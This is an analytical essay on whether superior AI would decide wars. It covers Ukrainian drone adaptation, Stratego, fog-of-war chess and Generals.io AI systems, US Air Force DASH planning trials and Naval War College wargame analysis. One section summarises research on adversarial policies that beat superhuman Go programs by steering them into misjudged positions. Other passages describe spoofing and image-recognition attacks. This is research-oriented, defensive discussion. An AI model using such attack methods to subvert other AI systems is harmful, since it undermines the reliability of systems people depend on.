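People who expect superior intelligence to decide wars can reasonably reply that adapting is itself a thinking task. Someone has to work out why the drones crashed, guess what the enemy changed, and design a countermeasure. On this view, the enemy's ability to adapt is no obstacle in principle, because the side that does this work faster will always be a step ahead. An AI strategist might study wreckage, intercepted messages and the enemy's purchases of parts, and have the next countermeasure ready before the enemy's new weapon appeared. In the model, it would shorten both its own *T* and the enemy's τ.

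Drone warfare also suits machine learning better than most military decisions do. Hunter and Bowen doubted that machine-learning systems could find the right explanation for a puzzling observation. A general has few chances to test an explanation, but a drone team can check its guess by flying again the next day. Ukraine also has a great deal of the necessary data. According to The Insider, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said in May 2026 that foreign partners could train their AI models on data from the war.

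Fedorov built his strategy on the same idea. Janes reports him saying in June that Ukraine would be at a disadvantage in a conventional war of attrition and had to keep a lead in innovation. CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* gives this view some support. Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, which CFR attributes largely to its expanded drone operations. But SpaceX had just cut off Starlink satellite terminals that Russian units were using without permission, which probably also helped. The Institute for the Study of War thought the Ukrainians were exploiting the resulting confusion.

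Simulation can catch some failures early, but even a clever design still has to pass flight tests. In early July 2026, Ukraine's military invited many manufacturers to try out interceptors against the jets. Reuters' sources said that many were hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 km/h, and some crashed into fields and forests. By September, more than 60 companies were working on the problem, but only a handful had shown results.

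Production takes longer. Ukraine had the idea of fibre-optic drones at least two years before Russia began making them in large numbers, but Russia got the benefit. In razomua.media's *Why Ukraine's Advantage in Long-Range Drones Is Melting Away*, Valentyn Badrak, who directs a Ukrainian centre for army research, argues that Russia competes by copying and scaling, and that this is why Ukraine's lead in long-range drones shrank within the first half of 2026. Ukraine's own output rose from about 5,000 drones a year in 2022 to 4.5 million FPVs in 2025, by the Australian Army Research Centre's count. Yet the government can afford only about a third of what its arms industry could produce, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. Official purchasing causes further delay. In UNITED24 Media's *The Strategies and Challenges That Could Decide Ukraine's Fight in 2026*, the chief of staff of a drone regiment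 complains of equipment that "arrives six months late when it's already obsolete". Brigades have set up workshops to modify it themselves.

Soldiers also have to learn to use each new device, and Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that armies can start this training earlier but can't shorten it. Supply is a further constraint, because both countries depend on Chinese chips, magnets, motors and batteries, and China has restricted exports. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reports that restrictions on American satellite services also exposed Ukraine's dependence on them. Air-to-air missiles have become so scarce that pilots increasingly attack jet drones with cannon and risk flying into the debris.

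The model shows roughly how much these limits matter. Suppose an eight-week cycle consists of two weeks of design, two of testing, three of production and one of training. An AI system that designed everything instantly would cut *T* to six weeks and raise the average advantage by a third. Doubling the advantage would require cutting another two weeks from testing, production or training. AI could help with those stages too, for example by scheduling a production line, but narrow systems can do much of that work.

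A second Atlantic Council article, from July 2026, suggests that when both sides adapt quickly, "Surprise gives way to absorption, and industrial depth begins to matter more." The jet drones fit this description. A much better thinker would gain most while the enemy was still slow to learn, and less as the enemy improved. Neither side's inventions have decided the political outcome of the war after nearly five years, although Ukraine might well have lost by now without its own.

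It is also unclear whether a single superior mind would have learned faster than the Ukrainians did. They learn in hundreds of companies and many front-line workshops, and Kirichenko thinks the way to stay ahead is to keep developers and soldiers in very close contact. A general AI could collect and compare what all these groups discover, which no human office can do completely. Many of the problems it passed along would be narrow. For instance, hitting a jet head-on with a slower interceptor requires a computer to calculate the jet's flight path precisely, and Ukrainian crews have already done this with guidance software.

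### Deceiving the machine

As armies rely more on software to detect targets and steer weapons, their enemies have more reason to deceive it. Decoys are the simplest way to do this. Russia sends cheap imitation drones along with its Shaheds so that the defenders waste ammunition on them. Decoys also distort the statistics, because a decoy that draws fire has served its purpose even if it is shot down. UA.News includes decoys among the "other types" of which Ukraine stopped 91%.

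A subtler method is spoofing, or transmitting false satellite-navigation signals so that a drone miscalculates its position. Ukraine diverted some Russian drones this way until Russia fitted many of its jets with 16-channel antennas that resist spoofing. A Ukrainian defence company now proposes using many transmitters together, so that the autopilot gradually steers the drone away from the city while its instruments show it on course.

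Image recognition has its own weaknesses. Hughes (2020), in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, describes how researchers used a few strips of tape to make a driverless car misread a stop sign as a speed limit, and how others painted a toy-sized turtle so that a program consistently took it for a rifle. Today's systems are much better but may still be vulnerable, since people have found ways to exploit game-playing programs far stronger than themselves. Hughes worries most about an enemy who makes harmless things look like targets. An army's speed could then become a disadvantage, because a system that picks a target in seconds leaves little time for anyone to notice the mistake.

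Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, draws a general argument from such examples in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). He rejects the hope that enough sensors and computing power will give commanders a complete view of the battlefield. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of the book, gives two reasons. The first is that some of the data will be false because of faults or enemy deception. To decide which reports to discount, a system needs a theory of what makes them unreliable, and any further data it uses to check that theory may be false too.

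The second reason comes from computer science. A system has to work out which possible situation best fits all its reports. Each uncertain yes-or-no fact, such as whether a certain battalion has moved, doubles the number of possible situations, so twenty such facts allow about a million and forty allow about a trillion. More sensors rule out some of these but also add reports to reconcile, and Geist argues that the computing needed can grow faster than computing power does.

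Geist adds that the enemy will adapt. If one country tries to track another's mobile nuclear missiles, the second country can test decoys and other countermeasures on simulations of its own forces, which it knows far better than the attacker does. He thinks AI would help the hiding side most. He imagines "fog-of-war machines" that would combine AI-generated fakes, signal spoofing and radar deception to create illusions, as Karadeniz (2025) describes in a review of his book, also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. His view conflicts with that of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think the prospect of a rival building superintelligence could create an opportunity for a disarming strike, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

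Lin admires the book but qualifies its argument from computing. A problem that is hopeless in the worst case may be manageable in the situations that arise, and a nearly best answer often takes far less computing than the best one. Hunter and Bowen's argument from *Magic: The Gathering* has the same weakness. The argument from deception is harder to answer, since a deceiver will try to create exactly the situations that the system handles badly. Paul Van Riper did something similar to Blue's sensors in 2002 by using couriers and lamps.

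The front line in Ukraine is a partial counterexample. Kostiuk and colleagues report that several enemy drones watch every kilometre of it at all times, so soldiers move in groups of two or three and any vehicle is in danger. Armies there can see more of the enemy than they used to, despite decoys and spoofing. Geist's case is stronger for nuclear forces, because the attacker needs near-perfect information. An army that finds 95 of 100 hidden tanks has probably won the battle, but a country that finds 95 of 100 hidden nuclear launchers still faces the other five. A more intelligent enemy would also be better at hiding its launchers.

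## AI systems that beat the best humans at games of hidden information

Between 2024 and 2026, AI systems beat the strongest human players at three games that hide much of the board from each side. Players have to scout, bluff and guess what the enemy is doing, much as commanders do. The games have fog and an opponent who reacts, but almost no friction, because the pieces always move as ordered. They can help to show whether fog alone protects a weaker mind from a stronger one. Each system plays only one game.

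### Ataraxos at Stratego

Stratego is a board wargame for two players. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including soldiers of different ranks, bombs and a flag. The opponent can see where the pieces stand but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and the higher rank usually wins. A player wins the game by capturing the opponent's flag.

In Stratego, a player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways. In the two-player poker that AI systems mastered in 2017, an opponent can hold only 1,326 hands, and the methods that worked there require too much computation as the number of possibilities grows. Google DeepMind (2022) reported that its program DeepNash reached the top three on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform, but the best humans remained ahead.

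Bluffing makes Stratego hard to calculate. The right move depends not only on the position, as in chess, but also on what the player would have done with different pieces. If he advances boldly only with his strongest piece, his opponent will run from every bold piece, and he can then gain by advancing boldly with weak ones. But the more he bluffs, the more his opponent expects it and the less effective each bluff becomes, as one of the researchers behind a newer program explained in the MIT News article *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026).

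That program is Ataraxos. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail, and *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026. Ataraxos learned by self-play, playing 163 million games against itself and becoming more likely to repeat choices that led to wins. It studied no human games. One network learned to arrange the pieces and another learned to move them.

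When a game rewards bluffing, a program trained by self-play can cycle through strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that often meets rock switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. To prevent this, the researchers penalised Ataraxos for straying too far from random play. They started with a strong penalty and large changes to the program's strategy, then reduced both as training went on. If they reduced the penalty too fast, the program's play became predictable and often easy to exploit.

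Ataraxos also runs a search before each move. A third network, trained on the self-play games, uses the game so far to generate plausible versions of the opponent's hidden pieces. The program tries its candidate moves in these versions, plays each game forward by up to 40 moves, and averages the results. It then makes the more successful moves more probable and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. The search takes about 1.3 seconds on average, less than a human player needs.

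In summer 2025, the Stratego program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. It won 15, drew four and lost one. Sokota and colleagues had told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to him. They spread the games over three weeks so that he could look for weaknesses, and paid him extra for every win or draw. At the world championship soon afterwards, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

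Only the human could adapt in this match, and he still lost badly. He may have had too little time, or the program may have had few weaknesses that a person could find.

The program uses some popular bluffs less often than human players but takes risks that experienced players usually avoid, according to Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* (2026). Gabriele Farina, one of its designers, says in Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) that a person may panic when his most valuable piece is exposed, while the program does not give away its secrets by overreacting. Compagnoni expected a machine to escape this kind of friction, which arises in the commander's own mind.

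Ataraxos is also relevant to Geist's argument that the possible situations in war multiply faster than computing power. It handles the vast number of possible arrangements in Stratego by sampling plausible ones and ignoring the rest, which supports Lin's reply that finding a nearly best answer can take much less computation than finding the best one. But it learned which arrangements were plausible from millions of games in which it could check its guesses afterwards, and no army has such a record of its enemy.

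Training took 16 high-end graphics processors a week, plus four more for four days to train the network that guesses hidden pieces. Infobae puts the cost at less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. At that price, almost any army could afford a similar system, so the first army to own one would probably not be the only one for long.

### Fog-of-war chess and Generals.io

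In fog-of-war chess, each player sees only his own pieces and the squares they can move to, and wins by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that chooses moves by searching during the game. Obscuro lists every position that fits what it has observed, usually no more than a million, and picks a few hundred at random. From these it builds a tree of moves and replies, and looks for a strategy for each side such that neither could do better by changing only its own. It recalculates these strategies as it extends the tree, until its time runs out. It evaluates positions with part of Stockfish, an ordinary chess program that assumes both players can see the whole board.

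Obscuro, running on consumer hardware, beat the world's top-ranked player by 16 games to 4 and won 97 of 100 games against other players. Each player had three minutes plus two seconds per move, which is normal for this game but probably suits a computer better than a person.

Zhang and Sandholm also measured how much extra thinking time helped Obscuro by having copies of it play each other. Every doubling helped, but later doublings helped less. A copy with an eighth of a second per move scored 56.4% against one with a sixteenth, while a copy with 16 seconds scored only 52.3% against one with eight.

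Generals.io is closer to war in one respect, because the players have to build up their armies as they fight. Each starts with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares. They move simultaneously every half second, capture territory that produces more troops, and win by taking the enemy's general. A player sees only his own squares and those next to them, plus a scoreboard of each side's total land and troops. He can feint on one side while sending his main army round the other, out of the enemy's sight.

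Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors. It learned only by self-play, was rewarded only for winning or losing, and doesn't search ahead when choosing a move. A laptop could run it at the game's normal pace. It finished first in all ten weekly rankings over two months. By 20 September 2026 it had won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, and had won 32 and lost 18 against the other top human. An earlier count, in Straka's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (2026), gave 199 wins and 70 losses against the two together.

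Straka and colleagues looked inside the network for signs of how it copes with fog and found one component that seems to track where the hidden general might be. After the two armies had met, but before the agent had seen the enemy's general, this component pointed to within one small block of the general's position 79% of the time, against 12% for random guesses. They caution that this doesn't prove the agent uses the component to choose its moves.

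| System | Game | How it chooses moves | Result against the best humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos | Stratego | Self-play, then search at move time | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss |
| Obscuro | Fog-of-war chess | Search at move time, with a borrowed chess evaluation | 16 wins, 4 losses |
| Straka and colleagues' agent | Generals.io | Self-play alone | 189–67 and 32–18 |

Hidden information and bluffing evidently do not protect human players on their own. Anyone who thinks that uncertainty alone makes superior calculation useless in war has to explain why it didn't in these games. The machines' margin may partly reflect how few people play these games seriously. Fog-of-war chess had about 19,000 active players on its main website in 2025, and it might produce stronger champions if it had as many professionals as ordinary chess. But more professionals would narrow the gap only if people still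 had a lot to learn about the game, and in that case a machine could beat them by learning it first.

### The ceiling that game theory sets

Even a perfect player can gain only so much from hidden information. Suppose an attacker can take a northern or a southern route, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one. An attack succeeds with probability 0.9 on an unguarded route and 0.3 on a guarded one. If the defender guards the north with probability *g*, the attacker's chances are:

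attack north: 0.3*g* + 0.9(1 − *g*) = 0.9 − 0.6*g*

attack south: 0.9*g* + 0.3(1 − *g*) = 0.3 + 0.6*g*

If the defender tosses a coin, *g* is 0.5 and both routes give the attacker 60%. The attacker can also guarantee himself 60% by tossing a coin. Choosing at random with set probabilities is called a mixed strategy, and the 60% that each side can secure with one is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game between two players with directly opposed interests has such a value.

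A clever attacker can win more than 60% of the time only if he can partly predict which side the defender will guard. If he knows that the defender guards the north 70% of the time, he can attack in the south and win 72% of the time, a gain of 12 percentage points. The defender can remove this gain by going back to tossing a coin, which doesn't require him to be clever or know anything about the attacker. The attacker also takes a risk by being predictable, because if he always attacks in the south and the defender notices, the attacker's chance of winning falls to 30%.

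This ceiling did not help Niemeijer because flipping a coin is rarely the best way to choose a move in a real game. The best probabilities depend on every piece and everything the opponent has seen, and people can't work them out at the board. Careless randomising also weakens play. Obscuro chooses among three moves at most, and a version that Zhang and Sandholm allowed to randomise more freely scored only about 30% against the standard one.

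The two sides in Generals.io start on equal terms, so, as Straka explains, a player with a perfect mixed strategy would win at least half their games on average against any opponent. Mithraaaa won 26% of his games against the agent. He could in principle raise that to 50% by playing better, without any new weapons or information. By the same reasoning, even a machine far more intelligent than this agent could not expect to win more than half its games against a perfect opponent.

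War seldom starts on equal terms. A small country's best mixed strategy might give it only a 10% chance against a large one, and being unpredictable would not raise that chance any further. A superior mind might also improve its odds by changing the game. If the attacker in the example finds a third route as good as the others, and the defender can still guard only one, the attacker's chance of success when both sides play their best rises from 60% to 70%. A weapon that raises the chance of success on a guarded route from 0.3 to 0.5 has the same effect with two routes. The defender cannot prevent either gain by choosing at random which route to guard, which is another reason to expect more from invention than from outguessing the enemy.

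### How repetition turns an edge into near-certainty

The agent's 74% success rate against Mithraaaa would leave plenty of doubt about a single game. Over a series it becomes much more reliable. If a player wins each game with probability *p* and loses with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, his chance of being first to four wins is:

*p*⁴(1 + 4*q* + 10*q*² + 20*q*³)

The four terms in the bracket cover the cases in which he loses no games, one, two or three before his fourth win. With *p* = 0.74, he has about a 92% chance of winning the series. Even a 55% chance of winning each game, which gives only a 61% chance of winning a first-to-four series, gives about 84% in a first-to-51 series. A believer in AI strategists can therefore argue that a modest advantage in each decision would decide a long war.

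The calculation assumes that the games are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next and no common cause affects them all. Suppose instead that a strategist has an 80% chance of having understood the enemy correctly before the war, and that he wins each campaign 85% of the time if he has and 30% if he hasn't. His average chance in a single campaign is still 74%, but his chance of being first to win four campaigns falls from 92% to about 82%. More campaigns would not help, because his chance of winning a very long series is almost exactly his chance of having understood the enemy, which is 80%.

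A country may also be unable to continue after its first defeat. Niemeijer began each game with a full set of 40 pieces, but an army that loses its tanks in one campaign has to fight the next without them. Some parts of war do offer many trials. Drone crews in Ukraine fly thousands of missions, so a slight improvement in a guidance program will become apparent within weeks. Russia's decision to invade in 2022, however, was a single trial. Repetition therefore helps the more intelligent side most in tactics, where Clausewitz also thought theory was easiest, and least in the choices that determine what the war is about.

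### The blind spots of Go programs

Both players can see the whole board in Go, but the game has produced the best evidence of how a superhuman program can lose to an inferior one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained programs to attack KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attackers won by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudged rather than by playing good Go. KataGo was especially vulnerable when a group of its stones formed a loop and was about to be captured.

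One attacking program could still beat KataGo even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. A Go expert on the research team learned the attacker's method and used it to beat several superhuman programs convincingly, without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games. The developer added more positions in February 2024, but another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was examining 65,536 positions per move. The training had probably made attacks harder to find, since these win rates were lower than the original attack's, but it had not removed the weakness.

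Self-play helps explain such failures because a program that learns only from games against itself gets little practice in positions it would never enter. Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent also learned by self-play and might have similar blind spots. Niemeijer had 20 games to look for one in Ataraxos, while a trained attacker can play vast numbers of games against a copy of its target, so his failure is only weak evidence that Ataraxos has none.

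An AI strategist would be more vulnerable if the enemy had a copy of it. An enemy that stole one, as Aschenbrenner fears China might, could search for blind spots in secret and save them for the war. Without a copy, the enemy would have to experiment on the battlefield, where each failed attempt gets people killed and gives the strategist's owners a chance to notice.

Human supervision might help, because people can easily handle the looped positions that defeated KataGo. But the supervisor would have to know when to intervene. A superhuman player is valuable because it makes moves that people would not have chosen, so a general who overruled every order that looked wrong to him would also lose many good ones.

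### What the games leave out

Sokota and colleagues say that their methods put practical AI within reach where people can build "fast, accurate simulators". That condition is easy to meet for a board game. Straka and colleagues checked their simulator by replaying 10,000 real games, and it matched them on every square at every turn. No military model of war comes close to this accuracy. A system that learned by self-play in the RAND combat model might learn to exploit that model's reversals.

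The uncertainty in these games is also unusually well defined. A Stratego player does not know where his opponent's strongest piece is, but he knows that there is exactly one, what it can do and that it must be on the board. Obscuro can list every possible position because the rules define them all. By contrast, coalition planners in 1991 did not know how many nuclear sites Iraq had or which methods it was using there. The games also have no false reports, since anything a player sees on the board is really there.

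Orders in these games also almost never go wrong. The Generals.io agent won 22 of 23 games against the best earlier program that had learned to play, and lost the other because its connection failed. The failed connection was an example of what Clausewitz called friction, which armies face every day, and better play could not have prevented it.

The players also agree on what winning means. In Stratego, capturing the flag wins the game, while governments at war change their aims, disagree with their allies and sometimes both claim victory. Two enemies may both prefer a ceasefire to fighting on, so one side's gain is not always the other's loss. Von Neumann's guarantee doesn't apply in such cases, or when there are three or more players. AI has also done less well where players depend on partners. According to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, an AI system beat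 world champions at bridge in 2022, but only in a simplified version that left out the bidding, when partners exchange information about their cards.

Above all, the opponents could not change the game the way Van Riper did in 2002 with his couriers and lamps. Niemeijer could not add a piece, bribe the referee or refuse to accept that he had lost. A self-play system can learn new rules quickly. Sokota and colleagues trained a separate version of Ataraxos that beat three champions at Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, but they knew the rules before they started. In a war, someone first has to discover what the enemy has changed and then write it into the simulator correctly while the fighting goes on.

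## US military trials of AI planning tools

Since 2025, the US Air Force has been testing whether AI tools can plan air operations faster and better than its own crews, in trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The tools do real military staff work, such as choosing which aircraft and weapon to send against a target, so the trials resemble war more closely than Stratego does. But the winner is harder to determine than in Stratego, where capturing the flag decides the game, because the Air Force has to judge whether a plan looks workable.

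### DASH-2: ten plans in eight seconds

DASH-2 took place in Las Vegas in summer 2025. Six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that pick the best available weapon for destroying a given target. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley's official account, describes how the developers watched crews do this by hand and then wrote software to help them. At the end, the Air Force compared crews using the tools with crews working without them.

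Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, told reporters that people using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. But he admitted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that some of the software's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day. An officer in a hurry could easily miss such a mistake, because the rest of the plan looks sensible.

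The official account is more favorable. Henley writes that the software was about as accurate as people and produced 30 times as many options. Both accounts can be true, since human crews also propose plans that don't work. Henley also acknowledges that one tool's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time, but says one change to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. The higher figure is a projection, because the trial ended before anyone tested the change.

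The speed figures are harder to reconcile. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or one every 0.6 seconds, which is close to the general's figure. Breaking Defense calculated from his numbers that the software was 400 times as fast as the crews. But Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the project, put the gain at 16 times. The officers may have timed different things. Counting plans per second also overstates the advantage of a program that can list hundreds of variations on one idea.

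A commander cares more about how long he waits for a usable plan. Suppose an officer needs a minute to check each of the ten machine plans. He would finish in a little over ten minutes, compared with the crew's 16, saving about a third of the time. He could save more if he stopped at the first good plan, or if the software could reliably check its own plans.

### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

In September 2025, American, British and Canadian crews took part in DASH-3. This time the tools had to propose whole courses of action. For example, a bomber may be able to approach its target from several directions, and each route has its own risks and needs different support from tankers, cyber units and aircraft that suppress air defences. The problems ranged from routine ones, such as moving aircraft whose base had been damaged, to more obscure ones, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was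 adrift.

According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, crews typically took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and the Air Force considered 48% of those plans viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

| Trial and measure | Human crews | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, time and number of plans | 3 in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds |
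| DASH-2, accuracy | About the same as the software | 70% valid for one tool |
| DASH-3, time | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| DASH-3, viable and valid plans | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The DASH-3 result compares the best tool with human crews overall. Picking the best of several tools exaggerates its quality even when the judging is fair. Suppose six equally good tools each produce workable plans 80% of the time, and the judges look at 30 plans from each. The highest of the six scores would be about 89% on average. Those nine extra points of luck can't explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but a fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or average tools with average crews.

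The crews also worked under unusual conditions, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put them under stress and gave them an hour to solve unfamiliar problems. Most participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the real command networks are classified, everyone used unclassified imitations.

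The scenario was new to the software too. People and machines received the same briefing, about 20 pages of orders and tables of weapon statistics. Crews forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, while the best tools retained all of it. That advantage would matter in the first days of a war against an unfamiliar enemy. However, the 97% tool's time of less than a minute does not include the work its company did to prepare the briefing for the software, which involved putting all the data into a consistent form and adjusting every spreadsheet.

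The Air Force, which wants such tools, judged the plans itself. It has not published a full method, so outsiders don't know how many plans each percentage is based on, or whether the judges could tell which plans came from machines. The official speeds are also slightly inconsistent. The release calls the tools "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods, but cutting 19 minutes by 90% would leave nearly two minutes, and the reported time was under one minute.

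A low score for human plans also matters less if a commander needs only one good plan. If a crew offers three, each with an independent 48% chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³, or about 86%. The true figure is probably lower, because a tired crew may misread a table and repeat the error in all three plans. The commander also has to recognise which plan is good.

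DASH-3 is therefore fairly good evidence that well-prepared software can beat hurried people at combining a lot of new information, but weak evidence about experienced staffs doing familiar work. The time saved would also not always matter. The Air Force lists 13 steps in making an executable plan, and producing courses of action is only one of them. If the other 12 took two hours in total, cutting this step from 19 minutes to one minute would shorten the whole process by about 13%.

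### Plans that no enemy tried to spoil

The judges in DASH-2 and DASH-3 assessed each plan as written, and the published accounts do not describe anyone carrying out a plan against an enemy who reacted. Ohlund says the tools took account of risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, so "viable" presumably means a plan made sense on these points. A viable plan can still fail if a tanker arrives late or the enemy moves the radar the plan was meant to destroy.

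The trials therefore measured how good the plans were before friction began. DASH-3 included a little bad weather, but the simulation couldn't handle it properly, so people added it by hand by closing an airfield or delaying flights. No opponent was looking for the plan's weak point the way Van Riper did in 2002.

Later trials have not filled this gap. In May 2026, the Air Force and Space Force tested tools from several DASH events together in an experiment called MASH (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*). Ohlund said that decisions were much faster, but that his team was still analysing the data (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), which covers the DASH event that followed, does not mention a reacting enemy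 either.

A better test would have crews carry out both human and machine plans in a simulation against a human opponent who was free to respond. The software might do even better than in DASH-3, because it could replace a disrupted plan within a minute, while a human crew was still reading the first reports. It might also do worse if the opponent learned which plans it tended to produce and set traps for them.

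### Why cheap prediction can make judgement more valuable

The DASH tools work towards aims that people choose. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that better AI makes those people more important, because AI and human judgement are complements, the economists' term for goods that are used together. When one complement becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises. For example, when flights to an island become cheaper, more people want hotel rooms there.

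According to Georgia Tech's summary of the paper, a decision needs data about the situation, a prediction, judgement about how to act in line with one's goals and values, and an action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, so organisations make more predictions, which increases the value of good data and clear judgement. A company often has both, since it keeps detailed sales records and knows that it wants profits, but an army at war may have neither.

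A simple rule for deciding whether to bomb a bridge shows the difference between prediction and judgement. A government should attack if

*pB* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of destroying the bridge, *B* is the value of destroying it, and *C* is the cost, including civilian deaths and lost support abroad. An AI system can improve the estimate of *p*. Suppose it arrives at 70%. A minister who thinks the cost is half the benefit will want to attack, and one who puts it at 80% of the benefit will not. However accurate the 70% is, it can't settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what the war is worth.

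Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armies that adopt AI to become more complex, and their enemies to attack the data and judgement that the AI depends on. According to their abstract, reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), this is likely to bring uncertainty and organisational friction rather than rapid robotic wars or "decisive shifts in military power". Russian forces in Ukraine already use decoys to attack data in this way.

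Newer systems weaken part of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, which treated AI as a cheaper form of statistical prediction. That was reasonable in 2022, but Collins reports that the DASH-2 tools also ranked their recommendations by how well they fitted the commander's intent. This requires a modest form of judgement, because the tools must work out what a stated aim requires in a new situation. A language model could do more of this work, for example by questioning two ministers about the bridge and pointing out where their answers contradict each other. If machines can supply such judgement cheaply, they compete with the people who used to supply it and make human judgement less valuable, whereas cheaper prediction alone makes it more valuable.

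Their claim still holds for the choice of aims. A government could let a machine choose its aims too, but better forecasts would not be a reason to do so. The claim about data has also held up well so far, since the best tool in DASH-3 relied on a company that had carefully cleaned its data.

### "Super intelligence" in military texts

Some American military documents from late 2026 describe tests of ordinary AI as tests of "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers the same technologies that American law already classes as AI. These include any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions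 for goals set by people, so a simple route planner can qualify.

The Navy then told its staff to use the term in official writing, including wargame documents, according to Simkins's *A ‘super’ rebrand* (2026). *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps gave a similar instruction on 23 October, and that in November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office while continuing the same programmes. The new name is not evidence that the armed forces have a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

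The meaning could change, because the order also called for a proposed new legal definition by late November, but only Congress can enact one, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

### Global 21: finding the decisions that mattered

The US Naval War College recently tested AI for analysing war rather than planning it. Its Global 21 wargame brought more than 700 people to Newport, Rhode Island, for nine days of 20 hours each. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, the organisers, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, call it the largest and most sophisticated game in the college's history and refer to the AI tools they tried as "super intelligence".

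One tool, MAGE, came from the Air Force's wargaming institute. Analysts uploaded records during the game, and MAGE helped them identify findings relevant to the game's research questions. They kept these separate from the findings they reached without it, then compared the two sets. They also tried several language models. Compton and colleagues conclude that the tools were "better at describing the game than at judging what mattered within it".

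In a wargame, a decision's importance may become clear only several turns later, once the enemy has replied. A commander might use most of his tanker aircraft to support a successful raid, then lose a ship two turns later because his fighters lack the fuel to protect the fleet. A summary might correctly list the raid as a victory and the loss of the ship as a defeat without connecting them. Experienced analysts look for such connections, and they know that losing a ship can matter more when no other ship could do its job.

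The records made this harder because several people might describe the same engagement, one using a ship's hull number and another its name, while the reasons for the decision were in a slide presentation and the results in a spreadsheet. Human analysts could fill the gaps because they knew the scenario and the people who had written the notes. Compton and colleagues recommend giving every unit a single identifier and linking each decision, with its time and stated reason, to its result. Better records would help today's analysts and allow fairer tests of future AI tools.

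The organisers limit their conclusion to the tools on their secure network and the data available. They give no scores, so nobody can tell how often the tools were wrong. The standard was the opinion of human analysts, who may also have misjudged some decisions. Finding out what a decision changed would require replaying the game without it, as researchers did with Iraqi mistakes at 73 Easting, but that is hardly practical with 700 players.

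Poor analysis is still a bad sign for anyone hoping that similar tools could direct a war, because a strategist has to recognise the important choice before making it, with less information than an analyst has afterwards. But it does not prove that a system would command badly, because a system may choose well without being able to explain its choices. A chess program, for example, can find the winning move without being able to write a sentence about it.

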